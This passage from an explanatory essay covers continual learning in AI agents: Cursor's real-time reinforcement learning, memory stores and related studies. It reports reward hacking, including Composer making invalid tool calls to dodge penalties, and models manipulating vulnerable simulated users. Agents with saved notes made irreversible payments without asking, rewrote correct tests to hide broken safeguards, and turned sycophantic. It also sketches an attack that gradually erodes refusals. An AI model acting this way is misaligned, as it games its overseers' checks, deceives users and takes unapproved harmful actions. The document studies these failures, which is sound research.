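Here *s* is the state of the developer's code, *a* is what the model does, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and *R* is the reward. The left side is the direction to change the weights to increase the average reward, *J*. The first term inside the brackets is the direction that makes the action more likely. Accepting a suggestion therefore makes the model more likely to make it again, rejecting it makes the model less likely to, and the size of the reward determines how much the weights change. Averaging over many suggestions gives the overall update.

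The formula requires actions from the model that is currently being trained. Each change to the weights produces a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If developers made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit came almost entirely from showing fewer bad ones.

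Tab only predicts edits, but Composer, Cursor's agent, also reads files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, checks the result on a set of coding tests and releases it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

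In A/B tests, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are modest gains across a very large number of interactions. The first two measures are close to the reactions that Cursor uses for training, so they show that training improves its targets but are weaker evidence about anything else.

Training on real users avoids the need to simulate them. Developers normally train coding agents in simulated projects, and a person using a computer is far harder to simulate than the computer itself. With real-time training, the `make check` correction would come from a real developer, and if many others objected to the same kind of guess, a new version that guesses less might be ready by that evening.

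Cursor also reported two side effects, both examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In the first, the training software discarded any example where Composer made an invalid request to use a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

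In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions instead. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is often right, as it was in the PAHF experiments. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply before Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward.

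Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder, because people trying to finish their work will notice when the agent doesn't help. This is plausible for broken tool requests. It is less plausible for faults that users enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed, or can't see, such as insecure code that passes its tests. The argument also depends on the reward measuring what users want, which it did not do in either of Cursor's examples.

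Reward hacking can also arise in training that doesn't rely on user feedback. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 after training it on 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as the previous version. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the company warned this had made the model more prone to reward hacking.

Cursor's most recent published figure for Composer's cycle is five hours, but it is unclear whether the cycle still runs. SpaceX has since bought Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, and by early November the Models menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* listed Grok and not Composer. Neither page indicates whether Grok learns from Cursor's users in the same way.

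The speed matters for safety because some faults take time to appear. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to conclude that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release nine more in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. But each step is small and the previous version is only hours old, so a fault that Cursor does notice should be easy to undo.

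### Has anyone shipped continuous weight updates?

Among the products with a published account, Cursor's Composer comes closest to continual learning, but each version's weights stay fixed while people use it, and Cursor tests the next version before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of continual learning excludes new versions, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the cycle that produces them is largely automatic and takes five hours.

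Reports about other products are less detailed. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, repeats Elon Musk's March 2026 claim that xAI was upgrading Grok 4.20 every week. Weekly upgrades could come from ordinary training runs or changes to the surrounding software, so the claim does not establish that users' conversations were changing the weights.

Google's sleep method is still research, and so is the work in a preprint that attracted attention in November 2026 because a model had edited its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that received graded answers to practice maths problems and could run short tests of its edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported for this version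 of the experiment. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and none of the material came from users.

### Training on approval can reward manipulation

Researchers had anticipated the GPT-4o problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Some users were easy to manipulate and would approve of harmful answers presented in the right way. Even when these users were a small minority, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the others.

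This is worse than flattering everybody, because a tester who talks to the model as an ordinary, sceptical user will see nothing wrong, and an average over all users will hide the harm to a few. The model in the experiment recognised vulnerable users without a store of personal notes, because people reveal a good deal about themselves within a conversation. Such a store could make these users easier to recognise.

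The study used simulated users, some of them designed to reward bad behaviour, so its results cannot show how often this happens in products. The GPT-4o incident provides evidence from real users that training on approval can push a model towards pleasing people at their expense. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, so the evidence for this more worrying part of the result still comes from simulation.

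The general concern in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is that an agent that learns on the job takes its training material from whatever job it has, whereas before release a company can choose the material and remove tasks that reward bad conduct. The paper compares this to people whose pay depends on billable hours, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites the student in Wang and colleagues' experiment who wanted homework that did not look AI-generated. The agent learned to do what the student asked, but a school would still object to it.

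### How far a change in weights can spread

The goblins spread from one personality to all of ChatGPT. In other experiments, changes spread further from what the training covered, and into more serious behaviour.

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, is the oldest of these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as extensively documented in models fine-tuned for a single domain. A model that learned only from Cursor's users might improve at popular programming languages and get worse at rare ones, and a test of only popular languages would not detect the loss.

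Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). One likely reason is that such data trains the model to comply with requests and includes few that it should decline. Most conversations with a coding agent are like this, so a provider that trained only on them could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

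In the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to programming. When the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, the effect did not appear. The code was much the same in both cases, so the models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as how to write insecure code.

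This matters for learning from users because a narrow habit can look tolerable when judged only where it arose. In a system like Cursor's, insecure code that developers accept would earn a good reward. It is uncertain whether feedback from real users would produce the broader effect, because Betley and colleagues used a dataset of only bad examples, and real feedback would be mixed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe both the goblins and emergent misalignment as cases where changing one propensity also changes another that seems unrelated. They expect similar failures in systems that learn continually, where many small updates can accumulate. For example, a coding agent that helps a security researcher could become better at attacking systems as a side effect of legitimate work. An attacker could also cause such a change deliberately, by asking a long series of harmless-looking chemistry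 questions that gradually shift what the model refuses. Both examples are hypothetical, but similar failures have occurred after one-off fine-tuning.

The effects of training can also spread in helpful ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that including code in a model's early training improves its reasoning in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues' shared model also benefited from its users' related preferences. But the same overlap between tasks produces both these benefits and the accidental harms, and nobody can yet reliably predict which a given update will bring.

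The share of weights a provider changes is also a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. The Rio Times reports that researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit was carefully chosen, and a random one of the same size would probably do very little. But a rule that allowed any update below a certain size would have allowed this one.

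### Ways to contain a change

A provider can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, a method called replay. The old examples help keep the weights near values that work for earlier tasks. Replay takes extra computing power, and it protects only the abilities that the old examples exercise. To preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests, for instance, the provider has to include such requests with the right responses.

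Another approach is to leave important weights alone and put new knowledge somewhere else. Google's sleep method combines both ideas. According to Search Engine Journal, the model first activates small groups of unused weights and moves recent material into them, so new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different areas, selects the useful ones and trains on them. In a test where the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages, its performance on the earlier languages hardly dropped, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it forgot them.

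The published tests covered translation, recall over long texts, factual knowledge and maths. They show that a model can learn new things without losing old ones, but they do not measure whether it stays honest or keeps refusing dangerous requests. A method could do well in all four areas and still spread a bad habit, because emergent misalignment does not require the model to forget anything.

Separate adapters limit who is affected, and removing one restores the original model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could confine an organisation's habits to its own agents if Cursor kept the weights separate. However, an adapter doesn't limit which behaviours change while it is active. If it learns to write insecure code, its users may also get the wider misalignment.

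Providers can also control what the model learns from. OpenAI and Cursor repaired their rewards after finding a problem, and OpenAI also filtered its data. Filtering becomes harder when a model learns continuously. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could feed a continually learning agent one harmless-looking example at a time. The same essay suggests turning learning off for certain exchanges, which would work only if the software could identify them.

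The essay's other main proposal is repeated character training, which teaches a model to keep particular values and behaviors. A provider could add a small amount each day before redeploying an updated model. This would fit easily into a cycle like Cursor's, whose published description includes coding tests but no character training. The essay suggests that a laboratory might require this training but reports no results.

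Experiments by Williams and colleagues give some reason for caution about corrective training. The researchers tried adding safety training while the model learned from user feedback, and using other models to filter out harmful responses. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the model manipulated people in subtler ways. If the model is still rewarded for pleasing users, each round of corrective training has to counteract that reward, and may teach the model to avoid only the forms of manipulation that the training covers.

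The last resort is to restore an older version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous weights and the fault had appeared in a single update. It could not do the same with the goblin habit, which had grown over several generations of models and was already in the next model's training examples by the time anyone found the cause.

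## Can memory alone make an agent more capable?

A provider can avoid many of the risks of retraining by leaving the model's weights alone and letting the agent keep notes. With these notes, the model may manage tasks that it fails on its own. People often assume that such an agent gets to know its users without becoming more capable, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's description of memory as looking things up fits this view. The description is accurate about the model, but people use the model together with its notes.

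### An experiment with bank customers

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking to customers. Another language model, GPT-5.2, plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent reads and changes records in the bank's database and passes if the database ends up in the correct state.

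The agent's instructions don't contain the bank's rules. It has to find them with a keyword search through about 700 policy documents, which makes the benchmark hard. In published results, the best models scored around 25%, and only about 40% when testers put the relevant documents in the prompt.

The baseline agent had this document search but remembered nothing between attempts. The learning agents had the same search plus a memory store, called Spark, which started empty. Every agent attempted each task four times, and finished its first attempt at all 97 tasks before starting any second attempt.

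After each attempt, the learning agent received feedback and wrote a lesson. In one version, the feedback showed only whether it had passed. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right answer. In the other version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, much as an employee might see how a supervisor resolved a case. It then wrote a rule for which action to take in which situation, copying product names and amounts exactly but leaving out the customer's personal details. On later attempts, the agent saw a rule only if it found it by searching the memory store.

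| Model and feedback | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, pass or fail only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as the baseline. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, while the version that learned only from whether it passed or failed solved five.

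The improvement came between attempts. On the first attempt, the baseline solved 6 tasks, the pass-or-fail version 5 and the version with corrections 9. These differences are small enough to be chance. By the fourth attempt, the pass-or-fail version solved 14 and the version with corrections 23. Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, went from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections, so memory can also help a stronger model.

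The figure of 22 is less reliable than this rise. According to the published record of every attempt, the agent solved three of the 22 tasks on its first try, before the store held any lesson from them. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few new tasks by luck too. The agent solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts, although six of those successes came on the last attempt, so the agent had no chance to repeat them.

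Tablan and colleagues ran each version only once, in one domain, with feedback that was always right, whereas real feedback is often late or wrong. They also work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, though they have released their data and code. The biggest limitation is that the agent repeated the same 97 tasks, so the results don't show whether it would do better on new kinds of tasks.

### Three explanations of a gain

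An agent's results can improve because its notes contain information the model lacked, because the notes help the model use an ability it already had, or because the agent has gained a new ability.

The developer's note about `make check` gives the agent information. A note to look for a project's own test command before trying the usual one helps the agent make better use of an existing ability, since a good coding model can already read a project's files but may not think to. An agent that kept notes on a programming language it didn't know until it could write original programs in it would have a stronger claim to a new ability, because it would be succeeding in cases that its notes don't describe. The boundaries between these cases are not sharp, since people can also learn skills from written information, such as a manual.

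Most of the gain in the banking experiment seems to come from new information. After a failure, someone gave the agent the right answer, which it could then retrieve from the store on the next attempt. The best models fail most of these tasks even with the right documents in front of them, so working out what the policies require must be much of the difficulty. A rule that states the correct action lets the agent skip that work. The agent that learned only from whether it passed or failed had to find a successful approach by itself, so its smaller gain is closer to better use of what the model could already do.

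Tablan and colleagues consider the objection that the store just holds answers. They reply that the simulated customers behave differently each time, so a rule helps only if the agent recognises that it applies, and that a second model can use the same rules. This shows that the rules are more flexible than an answer key, but not that the agent improved at banking in general. One result suggests that it didn't. When the agent first attempted the later tasks, its store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its first attempts were not better than the baseline's by more than chance could explain. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule.

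### Swapping the stores

A tester can separate the three explanations by keeping the model, tools and tasks the same and changing only the store. Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of the tasks in Anna's project with an empty store and 70% with the store it built while working for her. Any of the three could explain the extra 30 points.

The tester then loads the store of another user, Ben, who works on a different project. If the agent solves 41% of Anna's tasks with Ben's notes, nearly all of its gain depended on information about Anna or her project. If it solves 65%, most of the gain was not specific to her. Next, the tester tries Anna's store on a project that neither user has worked on, because a gain there can't come from remembered facts about either project.

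| Comparison | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|
| Own store against an empty store, on familiar tasks | The notes help, for any of the three reasons |
| Another user's store against an empty store, on the same tasks | Some of what helps is not personal |
| Own store against an empty store, on unfamiliar tasks | The notes contain know-how that carries over |
| Own store against an empty store plus a short general hint or extra attempts, on unfamiliar tasks | The notes add more than a reminder, which makes a new ability more likely |

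The last comparison matters because a model that fails four times may still succeed on the tenth try, or after a hint such as "read the project's configuration first." If the model does as well with the hint as with Anna's notes, it already had the ability. The tester should also keep the amount of text the same in each condition and check that Ben's notes don't contain the same facts as Anna's.

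Tablan and colleagues ran a version of this test with two models in place of two users. They froze the stores that Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 had built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, compared with the 17.0% it reached while building its own store. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes from Mistral Large, a much weaker model.

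The notes were therefore not tied to the model that wrote them. However, both models faced the same 97 tasks that the stores came from, so the experiment did not test whether one model's store helps another on new tasks. It also did not test personal stores, since nobody in the experiment had one.

### Skills that help one task and hurt another

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a lesson carries over. Its agent repaired faulty programs from nine families of tasks, such as handling boundary conditions or putting items in order. The programs and test cases were new each time, but the repair rule stayed the same within each family.

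In each of 12 rounds, the agent attempted some repairs, and a language model used the results to propose a short instruction, which Cheng and colleagues call a skill. The software compared the old and new skills on separate tasks. It kept the new one only if the agent passed more hidden tests with it and did not do clearly worse on task families seen earlier. The weights of the model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, never changed.

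Cheng and colleagues first let the agent use one skill for everything. In eight runs that began with boundary tasks, the skill the agent learned from them raised its boundary score by 39.8 points out of 100. But it also lowered the agent's scores on four other task families by 11.7 to 46.1 points, and the overall score fell in six of the eight runs. The checks couldn't catch these drops because the first round had no earlier families to compare against.

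They then reused the same skills and recorded answers, but counted each skill only on boundary tasks. This raised the average score over the whole run from 71.3 to 81.6. An agent that never learned anything scored 77.5, so the skills hurt performance without this restriction and improved it with the restriction.

In a larger test of 27 runs with the families in varying order, agents with a separate skill for each family averaged 84.8, compared with 78.5 for agents with one shared skill and 79.3 for agents with no learning. Cheng and colleagues also tested the finished skills on a final set of tasks, deliberately supplying the wrong ones in some cases. The agent scored 86.2 with the skill for the right family, 76.4 with its original instruction and 68.6 with a skill from the wrong family.

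This is a store swap between families of tasks, and its result is evidence against a general improvement in programming. A better programmer should do at least as well on the other families, but the agent did worse. One of the skills ends with an instruction to count values where `low <= x <= high`. Qwen could already write that comparison, but it didn't know that this family of tasks required including both endpoints, and the visible examples in the later tasks didn't show this.

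The skills transferred to new programs within each family, so they were more than stored answers. But in the main experiment, the software was given each task's family, a label that requests in a real product don't have. When a trained classifier predicted the family instead, the average fell to 81.0, and most of the advantage over no learning disappeared.

Two further tests showed no clear benefit from learning. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 91.4 with separate skills and 90.9 without learning. It had less room to improve and accepted only two new skills, partly because many of its proposals hit a length limit. On 32 problems from HumanEval+, an outside programming benchmark, Qwen scored 89.5% with the shared skill and 91.4% with its original instruction. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the lessons improved Qwen's programming on other tasks.

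### Rewriting instructions or training weights

Some methods improve an agent's instructions while leaving its weights fixed. GEPA, for example, uses a language model to analyze records of past attempts and suggest better wording for the prompt, then keeps the versions that score well. Like training, this involves many attempts, a score and gradual improvement.

Researchers have compared GEPA and a similar method, ACE, with several kinds of weight training on standard benchmarks turned into sequences where new subjects appear and facts change. GEPA and ACE, which rewrite prompts, adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on the tasks that came later. Reinforcement learning on the weights was best at replacing outdated facts, though it could go wrong when the rewards were unreliable. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the answers of another model or of a better-informed version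 of itself. It built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts.

No method was best at everything, so the choice between editing text and updating weights depends partly on what has to change. Rewritten prompts have a weakness similar to the one Cheng and colleagues saw with a single shared skill, where an instruction that closely fits the current tasks can interfere with the next ones.

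### How far can notes go?

These experiments don't show how much an agent could learn from text with better notes and a larger context window. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that these improvements would be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent would write a few short notes to keep permanently in its context window, and longer documentation to keep on disk and read when needed.

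HunterJay estimates how quickly an agent's permanent notes would fill its context window. If half of a one-million-token window were reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens would be left for notes. An agent that did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, because most notes could point to documents, the space would last 500 days. By then the provider would probably have released a new model, which could inherit the notes, shorten them and carry on.

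HunterJay argues that agents don't yet do this well because good notes are hard to write. The agent has to separate what it learned in the current conversation from what any copy of the model would know, then predict how a future copy will read its notes. HunterJay suggests training this skill directly. A fresh copy of the model would attempt new tasks using the notes, and its results would determine the reward for the copy that wrote them, with a penalty for long notes. Most of the new tasks would be similar to the original, but some would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. HunterJay has not tested the idea.

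HunterJay distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and expects real gains in intelligence to come only with the next model. HunterJay argues that a company's agent mostly needs the company's information and can wait a few months for those gains.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes thinks this leaves out the most important part of learning. People who spend 20 years in a field acquire new concepts and build further concepts on them, and Byrnes argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old those concepts. He compares this kind of learning to the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that began with random weights and reached expert level by updating them over millions of games against itself.

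In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Someone puts a textbook on the subject into its context window and asks difficult questions that go beyond the book. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

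Byrnes's reason is that a model has too few layers to build up a whole unfamiliar subject in one pass. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. Because the weights don't change, the model has to start again from the raw text for every token. A student changes as she reads a textbook, and after a few weeks she can easily understand a sentence that made no sense to her at first.

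A commenter on the post objects that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. It can write down what it has worked out, and its early layers can read this on the next pass. With the right training, a model might learn to write explanations that suit how it reads, try several and notice which ones help. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this, and expects any such process to be messy and inefficient.

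Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text of the kind found in a textbook. A good textbook already explains that a matrix can be seen as a transformation, and if that sentence doesn't help a model with no grasp of the subject, the same sentence in its own notes won't either. So the disagreement is about whether any text could make a new concept usable in a single pass. Training a model without one subject would test this directly, but it would be expensive.

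The banking and programming experiments can't settle this, because their lessons, such as a rule about which card to offer a customer or an instruction to include both endpoints, use concepts the models already had. Both sides expect written lessons to work in such cases. Byrnes also cites reports that models fall back on familiar ideas in very original work, but such evidence goes out of date quickly as models improve.

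HunterJay and Byrnes disagree more about ordinary work than about science. HunterJay expects documentation to be enough for company-specific jobs. Byrnes expects models to struggle with unusual private codebases whose many parts depend on each other in ways that appear nowhere in the models' training data. Researchers could test an agent on such a codebase now, both with its accumulated notes and without them. If the notes helped it design new features as well as find the right files, that would support HunterJay's view.

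### What a limit on weights leaves out

A company might promise that its agents will never update their weights from users' conversations. This would prevent the kind of change that spread goblins through ChatGPT, but the agents' abilities could still change after release as their memory grows. Mistral Large kept the same weights throughout the banking experiment, so a test with an empty memory store would have shown a 6.4% success rate no matter how much the agent had stored by then.

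It may not matter which of the three explanations is right to someone deciding whether a particular task is safe to allow. If an agent's notes contain a working method for breaking into a certain kind of server, the agent can break in, whether or not the model has become better at hacking. The explanation matters for predicting what else the agent can do, because new information mostly affects the tasks it is about, while a new ability could affect tasks nobody thought to check.

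Notes can also spread faster than weights. Spark makes each lesson available to every agent connected to the same store, across users and models, without a training run or new release. With Sonnet 5's notes, Mistral Large scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 without notes (28.9% against 24.8%), though the margins of error overlap. A restriction on which models people may use for a task would not account for the effect of notes if it were based only on the model.

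A limit on weight updates still prevents broad changes that carry over to unrelated tasks, which these experiments didn't produce with text. If Byrnes is right, it also prevents an agent from building up whole new fields of knowledge on its own. But the evidence for a ceiling on text-based learning is an argument about layers and an experiment nobody has run, so a company that relied on that ceiling would need to keep testing its agents with their memory stores loaded.

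## What can go wrong when only the memory changes?

A note can make an agent less careful or less honest even if everything in it is true. For example, a developer might tell an agent to stop asking before it deletes scratch files. If the agent saves this as "does not want to be asked for confirmation", the note would also apply to the company's payments, which the developer was not talking about.

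*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave after harmless interactions like this one. It distinguishes two mistakes. An agent can write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it can read too much into an accurate record. (Kaiqu Liang also led the PAHF study.)

In their notation, sc(*H*) is the set of situations in which the original interaction, *H*, justifies some behaviour, and sc(*m*) is the set that the saved memory, *m*, covers. A note is too broad if sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*). Suppose acting without asking would do harm in 5% of an agent's later tasks. An agent that strictly follows the note "don't ask before deleting scratch files" causes none of that harm, while one that follows "don't ask" causes all of it. A raw transcript covers exactly what happened, so if an agent acts unsafely after reading one, it has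 misinterpreted the transcript.

### From a small chore to a large payment

The agents first did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

In a new session, the researchers gave the same model a more serious task, with either its note, a transcript of the chore or no memory. In 200 of these tasks, the details contained a reason to check with the user first. A language model rated the stakes out of ten, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

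The table shows how often five of Anthropic's Claude models took an irreversible action without asking, in the 100 tasks from areas of everyday life such as finance, housing and immigration.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
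| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The notes came only from coding tasks, yet they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding ones. In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, the model applied it in none of ten attempts, but with a note from a coding task that involved deleting some benchmark results, it applied it in all ten.

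The notes also made agents skip safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone. In another 100 tasks, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Sonnet 4.6 acted without running the check in 66% of the coding cases, although the user had only asked it to stop seeking confirmation.

Much of the harm came from how the Claude models wrote their notes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions, and a judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. But the transcripts also made every model less careful, so better notes would not solve the whole problem.

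An agent that ignored all saved permissions would also be wrong. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a study of when agents should act, ask or refuse, includes pairs of tasks that differ only in a stored preference. The agent should go ahead if the user has already approved the action, and ask if the user considers it irreversible. The agent has to work out which actions the permission covers.

### Requests for kindness and for criticism

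In a second set of experiments, users told the agent about a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness. Other users described a setback caused by careless feedback and said they were tired of reassurance. The agent saved a note, and in a new session it judged work that the user had supposedly written.

Notes about kindness made the models judge users' work more generously. When a user had written the weaker of two poems, every Claude model became more likely to prefer it, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem 21% of the time without a note and 55% with one. The effect on maths was smaller. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in users' solutions with a note and 22% without one. Of 20 comparisons across models and tasks, 14 showed a statistically significant shift in the user's favour.

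Notes about criticism had a larger effect. Without memory, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With such a note, Sonnet 5 did so in 65% of cases, Opus 4.7 in 61% and Fable 5 in 54%. A student who once asked for strict marking could be told that good work is flawed, and would have little reason to suspect that the note was the cause.

### Learning to change the test

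In the third set of experiments, an agent began by making a legitimate repair. It found that a test was failing because the code had been changed deliberately and the test was out of date. The code was read-only, so the agent updated the test. After ten such repairs, its notes often contained a rule to update the test whenever it didn't match the code.

Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 82% of attempts with notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 78% of attempts, Opus 4.7 in 77%, Opus 4.8 in 41% and Fable 5 in 5%.

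Most of these changes rewrote the correct test to expect the faulty result, so the test would fail if someone later fixed the code.

Transcripts of the same repairs had almost no effect, except on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in under 1% of attempts when it read the transcripts, compared with 82% when it read its own summary. The transcripts showed that the old tests were out of date, but the rule in the notes often left this out.

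Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, Sonnet 4.6's by four percentage points, and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. The researchers conclude that, within the Sonnet and Opus lines, memory makes stronger models cheat more.

Runs that hit a 300-message limit counted as not cheating, and notes changed how many runs hit it, which affects the overall cheating rates. Among finished runs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate still rose from 60% to 95% with notes, but Opus 4.7's rose only from 88% to 95%, compared with 19 points overall. Fable 5's rose from 22% to 34%, so its notes had more effect than the overall figures suggest.

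### How far the results apply

The sixth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, showed many of the same effects. With notes, it hid broken safeguards 96% of the time, up from 36% without them. It wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, and only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, but these notes still made it less careful.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how often such failures happen in products. The early conversations followed scripts, the serious actions were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made every later task go beyond what the memory justified. Five of the six models also came from one company.

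The researchers also loaded each memory automatically. A product that fetches notes by similarity might never retrieve a note about scratch files during a payment run. But Claude Code loads the start of its notes index in every session, so automatic loading is not unusual.

There is a little evidence from real users that memories become too broad. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, quotes a participant who found that it "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session". The agent had treated things the participant did occasionally as regular habits. This is one person's complaint, and the consequences were mild.

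### Remembered beliefs and flattery

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when the memory contains a user's mistaken belief. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception.

The tested model then answered the original question with either no other context, the whole conversation, or entries that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from the conversation. The researchers measured how often a correct answer changed to the user's mistaken one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

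| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Entries from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Entries from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On science and medicine questions, giving the models the whole conversation made no difference to sycophancy, and the memory systems raised it by only a point or two. The memory systems had a large effect on moral dilemmas. All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. Sonnet 4.6's rate, for example, rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. A model could reasonably give some weight to a user's moral view, since it is closer to a preference than a scientific mistake is, but the dilemmas came from a dataset that excluded controversial norms.

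The main cause seems to be what the memory systems leave out. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant explains why they don't. A system that extracts facts about the user may save the belief and drop the explanation. In the experiments, Mem0's results on moral dilemmas were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or disagreed (42.1%). When the user then accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%.

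The rate also depends on how the prompt presents the conversation. On moral dilemmas, it was 12.6% when the model saw the full conversation with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memory.

Several changes to Mem0 reduced the problem. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Recording the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the entries with a summary lowered it to 12.8%. The last two changes did not reduce accuracy on a separate test of recall. However, recording both sides often merged the user's belief and the assistant's correction into one confused opinion attributed to the user, and the summaries had no way to resolve contradictions as they accumulated.

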